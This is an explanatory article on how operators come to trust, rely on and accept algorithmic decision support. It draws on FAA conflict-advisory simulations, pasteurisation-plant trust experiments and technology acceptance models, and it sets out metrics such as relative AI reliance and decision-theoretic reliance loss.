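# Trust and acceptance of algorithms in operational work

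## What trust, reliance and acceptance mean

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers people's attitudes towards machines they cannot fully understand or check, and what they do with the output. Early work concerned autopilots and industrial plant. The subject now includes algorithms that advise air traffic controllers, hospital staff, weather forecasters and judges. These people are operators, meaning that they make repeated decisions in live work and answer for them. The algorithms are decision support tools, which make recommendations or predictions but leave the final decision to a person. Operators often ignore good advice from these tools, and sometimes follow bad advice.

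### A controller and a proposed turn

An air traffic controller watches two aircraft converge. The computer raises an alert and displays below it a flight number and "R30", which stands for a right turn of thirty degrees. The controller has seconds to decide whether to pass that turn on to the pilot.

In 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put eight controllers in this position in about 68 hours of simulated traffic. The tool, Conflict Resolution Advisory, computed a single solution for a predicted conflict and displayed it for at most 24 seconds. In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory*, Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (1992) reported that controllers needed 18 seconds on average to notice the message, read it and decide that the manoeuvre would work. The pilot then had to hear the instruction and act on it, so the researchers advised the software's designers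 to allow up to 49 seconds between the message and the pilot's first touch on the controls.

This setting already had most of the features that distinguish operational work. Alerts came about twenty times an hour, in traffic the researchers had deliberately made heavy, so the controllers faced the same kind of decision repeatedly. They remained responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. They also had little chance to check the software's advice, because the line of text gave the manoeuvre but not how the software had produced it. The advice did need checking. Cardosi, Warner and colleagues (1992) noted in *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* that an earlier version had no data on weather or restricted airspace, so it could propose a turn towards a thunderstorm.

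Even with better algorithms, human review and communication remain a bottleneck. *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that most newer methods for separating aircraft assume that the crew carries out the advice at once. In practice, the controller reviews the proposal, decides, and then talks to one crew at a time, by which time the aircraft may no longer be able to fly the proposed route. In September 2026, the FAA launched SMART, an AI tool that combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. Controllers also retain final authority over decisions with this tool, as WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported.

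### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on automation uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, here the algorithm, will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. People don't need trust to use a tool whose answers are certain, or to take a suggestion when nothing is at stake.

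Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour. Suppose a controller believes, from past alerts, that the turns the software proposes are usually wide enough. Such beliefs lead to trust, the attitude that the tool will help to keep aircraft apart. The controller then intends to follow the next proposal and, when the alert comes, follows it. Acting on the algorithm's output in this way is reliance. An observer can see reliance but has to infer trust, usually from a questionnaire.

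Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Other factors also affect whether an operator relies on automation, including workload, confidence in their own skill, and lack of time. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it.

Some researchers define trust as an intention rather than an attitude. The management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, reconcile this definition with Lee and See's. In their model, a person decides whether to trust a machine by weighing the attitude against perceived risk, meaning the gains and losses to expect without the machine's help. Their example is a driver who praises the navigation system's routes but stays on the usual road.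 By Lee and See's definition, that driver trusts the system but does not rely on it, whereas by Mayer's, the driver does not trust it. The attitude definition works better for studying whether trust leads to use, because a definition that includes willingness to act makes the link partly true by definition.

An algorithm's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs the job that people trust it to do. Acceptance is an operator's willingness to use a tool, whether or not the tool is in use yet. Adoption is continued use of the tool in routine work.

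Trustworthiness, trust, reliance, acceptance and adoption can each occur without the others. A controller who started last week may distrust a trustworthy tool because they mainly remember one bad proposal among many excellent ones. A controller may also trust the tool when they shouldn't, for example if a storm has moved into the sector and they have forgotten that the software has no weather data. Controllers who trust the tool may still not rely on it if they find a good turn before its message appears, and those who distrust it may rely on it when they have four conflicts on the screen and no better idea. Acceptance occurs without adoption if controllers want the tool but the agency never installs it, and adoption can occur without acceptance if a manager makes the tool compulsory.

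The 1992 simulation produced a split of this kind. Controllers evaluated 258 proposed manoeuvres and judged 193 of them, or 75%, acceptable. Six of the eight controllers told Cardosi and colleagues that they would not use the tool as presented, because it was not reliable enough. One said he would never use it, since he did not want to take his eyes off the converging aircraft, and only one foresaw occasional use, as a back-up. These answers are consistent with the 75%, because each rating covered one manoeuvre at one moment, and the researchers had told the controllers that they need not use a manoeuvre they approved. When controllers said whether they would use the tool, they were judging the whole arrangement, including the 53% of alerts for which the software had no solution to display.

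The controllers' behaviour fits their answers. In the first week of the prototype test, three controllers were free to use or ignore the advice. Cardosi and colleagues found that the controllers issued the proposed manoeuvre 16 times in 16 hours, out of some 300 alerts.

Even in such a count, agreement with an algorithm may not show reliance on it. Of the 193 acceptable manoeuvres in the later test, the controller gave no explicit verdict on 21. In those cases, the controller had issued the same instruction just before the message appeared, or did so immediately afterwards with no sign of having read it. Reliance is therefore hard to measure from agreement alone.

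### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. They also defined abuse, which is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. For a single piece of advice, over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is correct.

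Lee and See give examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of true conflicts between aircraft and goes off wrongly for 1% of safe pairs. If one pair in a thousand is in conflict, then 100,000 pairs contain 100 conflicts, of which the alarm catches 99. It also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. About ten alarms in eleven are therefore false despite the alarm's apparent accuracy, and an operator who learns to ignore it is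 responding sensibly to experience.

False alarms do not explain the controllers' refusal very well, however. They labelled only 76 of the 1,411 alerts as nuisances, though they passed over another 479 without a usable comment. Cardosi and colleagues put more weight on the fact that a controller who looked away from the traffic to read the list would often find no manoeuvre there. This was partly because the controllers themselves were slow. After the prototype test, the designers had increased the delay that the software assumed before an aircraft began to turn from 24 to 40 seconds, which ruled out more solutions.

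It is unclear whether the controllers' refusal counts as disuse, because disuse implies that the operator gives up a real benefit. The controllers thought 65 of the 258 manoeuvres unacceptable, mostly because the manoeuvre would not resolve the conflict or would create a new one with a neighbouring aircraft. The researchers did not test whether the other 193 were better than what the controllers would have done unaided. The controllers suspected that reading the message in a crisis took time and attention they could have spent on finding a solution.

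The same numbers show why high trust is a poor goal for a designer. A controller who trusted the tool completely would have passed on all 258 manoeuvres, including the 65. One who distrusted it completely would have thrown away 193 usable ones. What designers want is appropriate reliance, which means following the algorithm when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Lee and See's review made this its explicit aim, and trust calibration its main route there. Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the algorithm's trustworthiness. When trust exceeds the tool's capabilities, misuse becomes likely, and when it falls short, disuse does. (Confidence calibration is a separate matter, the match between the probability an algorithm states and how often it is right.)

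Matching trust to capability on average is not enough, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the tool barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A controller with highly specific trust might follow the software's suggested descents more readily than its suggested turns, and follow those turns more readily in clear weather than near a storm.

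Calibrated trust does not guarantee a good decision. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that a person can judge a machine's trustworthiness accurately and still rely on it when they should not, because they underestimate how well they would do without it. This objection is especially relevant to skilled operators. A controller deciding whether to accept a proposed turn compares it with the turn they would choose themselves, and misjudging either one can lead to a bad decision.

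### Acceptance and the technology acceptance model

Research on acceptance began separately, in the study of business software, and for a long time did not consider trust. Its best-known model is the technology acceptance model, which Davis (1989) introduced in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, along with questionnaires to test it. Perceived usefulness is how much people think a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they think using it would be free of effort. In the model, these two perceptions determine people's intention to use a system, and that intention predicts use. *Technology Acceptance Model* (Marikyan and Papagiannidis, 2023) traces the model to the theory of reasoned action, Ajzen and Fishbein's chain from belief to behaviour. Trust and acceptance researchers thus built on the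 same psychology but started from different beliefs.

Davis tested six questions on perceived usefulness and six on perceived ease of use in two studies, with a total of 152 users and four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with users' reports of their current use in one study, and 0.85 with their predictions of their future use in the other. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. Further analysis suggested that ease of use may affect use largely by making people find a system more useful. All the usage figures came from the users themselves, so the 0.85 is a correlation between their opinions and their own predictions, and is weak evidence of what they did a year later.

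Davis's ranking of the two perceptions agrees with what the eight controllers said. Five found the message format easy to understand, but almost none of the eight wanted the tool. Eight people are too few to confirm a model, but their answers illustrate that a readable display achieves little when users doubt that its contents will help.

Models of technology acceptance did not include trust at first. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, added social influence and practical support to the two original perceptions, usefulness and ease of use, but still did not treat trust separately. Researchers on online shopping added trust at about that time, because a buyer who finds a website useful and easy to use may still hesitate to send it money. For automation, the main step was the Automation Acceptance Model of 2012,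 in which Mahtab Ghazizadeh, John Lee (of Lee and See) and Linda Ng Boyle combined research on technology acceptance with research on trust in automation. Including trust makes more sense for systems that take over part of a judgement, such as how to keep two aircraft apart, than for tools such as word processors.

### The claim that trust must come first

A common-sense view of AI in operational work is that operators will not adopt a tool until they trust it, and will not trust it until they have the right information about it. Stated in these terms, the view can be tested against evidence.

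The first half makes trust a necessary condition for routine use, though it allows that trusted tools may fail for other reasons, such as cost or a bad screen layout. A hospital or an air traffic agency that makes a tool compulsory could be a counterexample, since its staff may use the tool routinely while distrusting it. Operators may also need to use a tool for some time before they can trust it, so trust may not come first. A weaker version, on which trust only makes adoption more likely, would avoid both problems but give much less guidance to anyone deciding what to build or when to introduce it.

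"The right information" consists of information requirements, the facts an operator must have to make a given decision about using the tool. For the controller, one such fact is that the prototype held no weather data. A controller who learns this should trust the tool less when there are storms, and may therefore use it more safely. So the information operators need to make good decisions may differ from the information that would persuade them to adopt the tool. A designer who measures success by rising trust could end up withholding the information needed for good decisions, which is the more important kind.

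## How trust in an algorithm forms and changes

An operator's trust can match a tool's trustworthiness only if it responds to evidence of how well the tool works. Some of that evidence comes from use, as when an air traffic controller sees whether a turn proposed by the tool keeps two aircraft apart. The rest comes from training, colleagues and the controller's existing beliefs about computers. Evidence from use usually comes last, after the operator has formed a view.

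### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the current situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For example, a controller learns about the software's performance by watching thirty good turns, and about its process by finding out that it has no weather data.

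People also infer one kind of information from another. After thirty good turns, a controller may infer that the method is sound, and a controller who understands the method can guess how it will perform in a new situation. Lee and See argue, largely from research on trust between people, that trust is more robust when it has more than one basis. A controller who knows only the track record has no other reason to trust the algorithm if that record gets worse.

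Researchers disagree about which basis of trust comes first. In 1985, John Rempel and colleagues proposed that trust between partners in a close relationship begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. Muir and Moray (1996) tested this in *Trust in automation Part II* and found the reverse. Faith best predicted operators' trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See explain this by noting that new operators had a written description of what the machine was for but no track record to judge it by. On this view, trust develops in no fixed order, starting from whatever information the operator gets first.

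Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students and got a third result, in which dependability was the best predictor of trust at the start and generally remained so. With so few people and three closely related ratings, a repeat of the experiment could easily give a different best predictor, so none of these sequences is a safe guide for designers.

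### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the influences on trust differently, into three layers, in a 2015 review of 127 studies in 101 papers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and the operator's mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Part of it exists before first use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar technology, and the rest changes during use as the operator sees how the system performs.

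People who trust automation more in general also expect more of a particular algorithm before they see it perform a task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people estimated how likely a simulated AI assistant was to answer correctly, before they had seen it answer anything in that task. Their estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

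People who are disposed to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people adjust better to differences in what the automation can do, though Lee and See say this explanation needs testing.

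A system's reputation can outweigh people's experience of it for a while. People respond more slowly to alarms that have often been false, but in one experiment a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted this effect. Early experiences also have a lasting effect on trust. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust and use it less than its later performance deserves. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines. If an agency installs a tool early and plans to improve it later, staff may therefore still trust and use it too little after the agency has fixed the early faults.

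### The pasteurisation plant

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from a simulated dairy. In Jieun Lee's rebuilt version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as output. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and can either let the pump adjust itself or type in its target rate. After each session, the operator rates the pump on a trust questionnaire. Experimenters can introduce a fault at a chosen moment, then track the ratings and the operator's choice between automatic and manual control.

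Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump kept to its target and how accurately the display reported what it was doing. Any sign of incompetence in the pump reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's output. Small, unpredictable errors damaged trust more than a large constant one, probably because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less. Distrust of a faulty component did not spread to similar but independent controllers. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise did the job by hand. They also monitored it less the more they trusted it.

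John Lee and Neville Moray used the plant in 1992 to study how trust falls and recovers. They made the pump miss its target by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%, either briefly or continuously. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. During a continuous fault, trust fell at first and then began to recover as operators learned to work around the fault, but it did not return to its earlier level.

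Lee and See suggest that the recovery was incomplete partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic pump at work, so they had little chance to notice that it had improved. Operators who distrust a system don't use it, and so get no reason to trust it more. Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow until one operator uses fully automatic control and another uses fully manual control.

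Decision support tools are easier to observe than pumps. A controller can read a proposed turn, ignore it and still judge whether it would have worked. Trust in such a tool can therefore grow before anyone relies on it, as long as operators keep reading the advice, which they may not do when busy.

Later replications have not reproduced every result from the plant. In Jieun Lee's, faults of every type had relatively small effects on trust. She attributes several differences from the original results to people now growing up with automation, but her groups were small, so the differences could also be due to chance.

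### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their operators' ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it, and with the products multiplied out it reads:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and t is the trial number. P is performance, as a percentage of the best the plant could achieve. F is the size of the fault, coded as 0 for no fault and from 1 for a 15% fault to 4 for a 35% fault.

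If performance is steady at 80% and there are no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. If a 30% fault (F = 3) then cuts performance to 60% on a single trial, trust drops to 5.7 on that trial and rises to 8.3, 8.6 and 8.8 on the next three. Most of the loss is recovered on the next trial, but the rest takes several more because each rating carries over 57% of the one before.

The fault term accounts for 2.2 of the 3.5 points lost, and the fall in output for only 1.2. Operators trusted the pump less because it was faulty, not only because they lost milk, which agrees with Muir and Moray's finding about harmless errors. The equation also fits what happened during continuous faults. If F stays at 3, its direct effect grows to 3.1 points and remains there, so trust can recover only through better performance. Operators improved performance by learning to compensate for the fault.

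Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding information from earlier trials did not improve the fit. Operators' previous rating already reflected those trials, so this doesn't mean that they had forgotten them. The coefficients describe inexperienced operators of one slow simulation and may not apply elsewhere. To adapt the equation for combat pilots, Raeth and Reising had to add a term for danger and extend the fault scale to total failure, and they acknowledged that they had no experimental data to support the longer scale.

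### Trust and self-confidence

An operator who rates their trust in the pump at 7 out of 10 may still run it by hand. In further experiments with the plant, Lee and Moray found that the choice depended on how operators' trust compared with their confidence in their own ability to control the plant manually. Operators tended to hand over control when their trust was higher and to keep it when their self-confidence was higher.

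John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a model that included operators' trust and self-confidence explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. This is high for a model of human behaviour, but the model also included each operator's standing bias towards manual or automatic control, so the figures don't measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone.

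People can sensibly decide whether to rely on automation by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, as long as both judgements are accurate. Often they are not. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another study, errors by a car navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they knew they could use their own knowledge of the streets, than in an unfamiliar one.

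Biswas and colleagues found that belief in the AI's accuracy and self-confidence both affected whether people answered a question themselves or let the AI answer it. They estimated that a ten-point increase in belief in the AI's accuracy raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. They describe belief in the AI as the main driver, but the effects are close enough in size that self-confidence deserves nearly as much attention, particularly among experts.

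A trainee may trust a tool enough to use it when a controller with twenty years' experience does not, even if both have seen the same record of its performance. If the experienced controller really is better than the tool, keeping control is the right decision, and a campaign to raise trust would do harm.

### Why failures weigh more than successes

Lee and See conclude that trust depends disproportionately on the worst things the automation does. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a controller thinks that a tool is either good, and right 99% of the time, or poor, and right 80% of the time. A correct turn is weak evidence that the tool is good, because a good tool is only 1.24 times as likely as a poor one to produce it. A poor tool is 20 times as likely to produce a wrong turn, so it takes about 14 correct turns to offset one wrong one. This imbalance depends on high expectations, and would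 vanish if the controller expected the tool to be right about half the time.

Trust can also change for less rational reasons. It is partly a feeling, and people react more strongly to a broken expectation than to a routine success. People who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it is good but imperfect. This can lead to algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better.

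A simple model shows how such weighting slows recovery. Let trust be a/(a+b), where a is the total evidence for the tool and b is the total evidence against it. Both start at 2, so trust is 0.5. Eight successes, each adding 1 to a, raise trust to 10/12, or 0.83. One failure that adds 4 to b then cuts it to 10/16, or 0.63. To get back to 0.83, a has to reach 30, which takes twenty more successes. If the failure had counted for 1 instead of 4, trust would have fallen only to 0.77, and five successes would have restored it.

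The weights in this example are invented, and fitted models give more mixed results. In Lee and Moray's equation, a rise in performance increases trust as much as an equal fall reduces it, and a separate fault term adds the extra penalty for failure. Trust also recovers much faster than in the counting model, where old evidence never loses its weight.

To estimate how firmly each person held their initial belief, Biswas and colleagues asked what the person would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. They then used the counting model to calculate how far the belief should move as real answers came in. With a and b both at 2, for example, one correct answer should move it from 0.50 to 0.60. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, or to 0.55 in the example. That estimate pools successes and failures, so it can't show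 whether failures counted for more. It does suggest that people are slow to learn a tool's true accuracy even when they see the correct answer every time, as these participants did, which is feedback many operators never get.

Researchers have also looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses. Lee and See list estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% from different systems, and conclude that there is no single threshold. Trust also depends on when failures happen, what their consequences are, and whether the operator expected them. People will rely on automation that has a fault if they learn about the fault in advance. Telling controllers that the software has no weather data could therefore protect their trust in it on clear days.

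### Errors on easy cases

People's trust in an algorithm depends on which errors it makes, as well as how many. In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people an automated aid for spotting targets on a screen. When the aid made mistakes on targets that were easy to see, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed help.

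One reason is that people can more easily recognise errors on easy cases. If a tool proposes a turn straight into a third aircraft, the controller sees the mistake at once. If it picks a slightly worse solution to a conflict between six aircraft, the controller may never find out. Controllers can therefore overrate a tool that fails only on hard cases and greatly underrate one that fails on a few easy ones.

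Errors on easy cases also affect what people believe about how an algorithm works. People naturally judge it as they would a human expert, who is unlikely to be good at hard cases after getting a simple one wrong. But an algorithm's weaknesses need not resemble a person's. Software without weather data could propose a turn into an obvious storm and still find better routes through crowded airspace than any controller. Explaining why the error occurred might help confine the operator's distrust to how the software handles storms.

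### When trust spreads from one task to another

The pump operators limited their distrust to the faulty component, but users of general-purpose AI may find this harder. Biswas and colleagues gave participants three tasks with what they presented as the same assistant. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. People whose belief in the assistant was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief about three points higher, although the tasks had little in common.

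The researchers treat any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. A person who doesn't know how a system works can reasonably take its skill at one task as weak evidence of its skill at another. But that evidence was misleading here, and it may be misleading in a hospital that uses one assistant both to summarise notes and to suggest doses. The dairy's pumps were visibly separate machines, whereas users of a single chat window have no such reminder that the assistant's abilities vary between tasks.

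### Who gets the credit for a correction

A patient or client usually sees an algorithm's work only through the expert who uses it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied trust from this position in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. They had 157 people play a student choosing courses with the help of a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid choice. The adviser then found the mistake by checking a rule book or asking an AI to check the schedule, or an AI monitoring the session flagged it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

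The mistake still lowered trust in the adviser, with or without the AI. Without AI, average trust in the adviser was 85 out of 100 if there had been no mistake and 64 if there had. When the adviser called on the AI, the figures were 83 and 67. People trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected the adviser as when there had been nothing to correct. Perhaps they expected software to know the rules and so learned little from its success.

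The AI may have reduced the effect of a mistake on people's willingness to use the adviser again. On a seven-point scale, willingness was 2.0 points lower after a mistake without AI, 1.2 points lower when the adviser asked the AI to check, and 0.6 points lower when the AI monitored the session. But these differences were not statistically significant, and with about 26 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI never made an error, so the results do not show how people would divide the blame if it had.

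The finding suggests that operators may resist a tool for a reason other than distrust. A doctor may believe that an AI checker is accurate and still not want it to correct them in front of a patient, because the correction could hurt the doctor's standing and the mistake might otherwise have been caught quietly.

### Experience with a coding agent

Laboratory studies rarely last more than a few hours, but usage records from AI coding agents, which write and run software on a person's behalf, cover far longer periods. In early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, required users to approve each action by default but let them approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users chose automatic approval more often. According to Blockchain News, new users did so in about 20% of sessions,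 and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%.

The rise in interruptions among experienced users looks more like a change in how they supervise the agent than a withdrawal from supervision. A user who approves each step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, but one who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also be better at recognising when the agent is going wrong. The rise therefore may not conflict with Muir and Moray's finding that people monitor trusted automation less.

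It is unclear how much of this change reflects trust, because the records show only reliance. Anthropic describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but notes that some users may just be adjusting the default settings to their taste. Some of the change is probably also due to selection, since people who distrusted the agent are less likely to have stayed for 750 sessions.

Approving each action is weak evidence of careful checking. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. It has since made a mode with fewer interruptions the default on most plans. The high approval rate might mean that users have stopped reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests are harmless. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how often users approve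 harmful requests.

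## How to tell whether reliance is appropriate

Appropriate reliance means following an algorithm only when it is right, so measuring it requires knowing both the correct answer and what the operator did. It also helps to know what the operator would have done without the advice.

### Questionnaires and agreement rates

Trust questionnaires measure none of these things, though people's answers partly predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a scale of trust in an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

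Questionnaires can also miss a change in behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an algorithm's verdict and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict. With highlighting, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Average trust on the questionnaire was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

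Some researchers instead ask people about their future behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chat interface with a dashboard for industrial tasks and measures "intended reliance", which is people's stated willingness to rely on the system in later decisions. Such willingness is closer to acceptance than to reliance.

Agreement rates record behaviour, but some agreement is coincidence, as in the 1992 air traffic simulation. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. But this count doesn't show whether the changes improved their answers.

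### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use the first decision, the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. They leave out cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps that answer is relying on the algorithm or on their own judgement. The remaining cases give:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions switched to correct advice ÷ all wrong first decisions that met correct advice

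Relative self-reliance = right first decisions kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

Suppose an operator makes 200 yes-or-no decisions, first alone and then with advice. Alone, the operator is right on 150. The algorithm is right on 170. It is right on 40 of the operator's 50 errors and wrong on 20 of the operator's 150 successes. Both are therefore right on 130 cases and wrong on 10, and they disagree on the other 60. If the operator never abandons an answer that the algorithm shares, then:

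Correct decisions = 130 + 40 × relative AI reliance + 20 × relative self-reliance

| How the operator uses the advice | Correct out of 200 | Final agreement with the algorithm | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 150 | 70% | 0 | 1 |
| Always follows it | 170 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on 28 of the 40 and resists on 12 of the 20 | 170 | 88% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
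| Discriminates perfectly | 190 | 90% | 1 | 1 |

The operator who always follows the advice and the one who sometimes rejects it both make 170 correct decisions, so accuracy alone does not show how they rely on the algorithm. The first accepts wrong advice 20 times, while the second accepts it only 8 times but also rejects correct advice 12 times.

This difference would matter if the algorithm got worse. If it were wrong on 40 of the operator's 150 successes instead of 20, the operator who always follows would fall to 150 correct. The other operator, switching and resisting at the same rates as before, would fall only to 162. If the algorithm improved, that would favour the operator who always follows.

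Agreement is even less informative. The perfect operator agrees with the algorithm on 90% of cases, and the one who makes 20 avoidable errors agrees on 88%. An operator could also reach 90% by switching to the algorithm's answer in all 20 cases where the advice is wrong and in only 20 of the 40 where it is right. That operator would get 150 cases correct, no better than working alone.

A single score that combines the two measures can rise just because people follow more advice from an algorithm that is usually right, even if they are no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without evidence that they helped people make that distinction.

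Schemmer and colleagues also set a performance threshold for appropriate reliance: the person and the algorithm together must do better than either alone. Neither operator with 170 correct meets it, because the algorithm alone also gets 170. The threshold is too strict as a general definition. If an algorithm is better than its operator and its errors are impossible to spot, the operator's best policy is to always follow it, but this can never meet the threshold because it only matches the algorithm's own performance.

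### When there is no first decision

Operators often see the advice at the same time as the case, so there is no initial decision to record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) built the measures in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* for this situation. The measures separate the quantity of reliance, or how often people follow the advice, from its quality, or how well they choose when to follow it. If an algorithm is right on 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it on 7, the person may make from 4 to 10 correct decisions, depending on which 7.

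Their quality score runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest accuracy possible given how often staff follow the algorithm and 1 is the highest. An agency could calculate it from ordinary records if it knew how often the algorithm was right, how often staff agreed with it and how often the final decisions were right.

A good score can mislead because it can reflect an operator's skill at the job rather than skill at using the tool. In the 200-case example, the operator who switches on 28 cases and resists on 12 scores 0.50, while the one who ignores the algorithm scores 0.67. The second operator scores higher without judging the advice, because their own knowledge leads them to disagree with the algorithm more often when it is wrong.

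### Relying the wrong amount and on the wrong cases

Operators can't always recognise wrong advice when they have to decide. Under the common definition of appropriate reliance, which Fok and Weld discuss in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), accepting wrong advice is still a failure. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare the operator with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

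For example, suppose 20 of the 60 disagreements occur in storms, where the algorithm is right on 5 and the operator on 15. The other 40 occur in clear weather, where the algorithm is right on 35 and the operator on 5. If the weather is the only useful clue, the best policy is to follow the algorithm in clear weather and reject its advice in storms, which gives 180 correct decisions. An operator who does this still over-relies five times and under-relies five times by the common definition, even though nobody with the same information could do better.

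Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the algorithm. They then calculate three scores to compare with the person's actual score:

- The baseline is the better of always following the algorithm and always following one's own judgement, which is 170 in the example.
- The benchmark is the best expected score with the available information. It is 190 if that information is enough to settle every case, and 180 if the weather is the only clue.
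- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score at the person's own reliance level.

The gap between the benchmark and the actual score then splits into two losses:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

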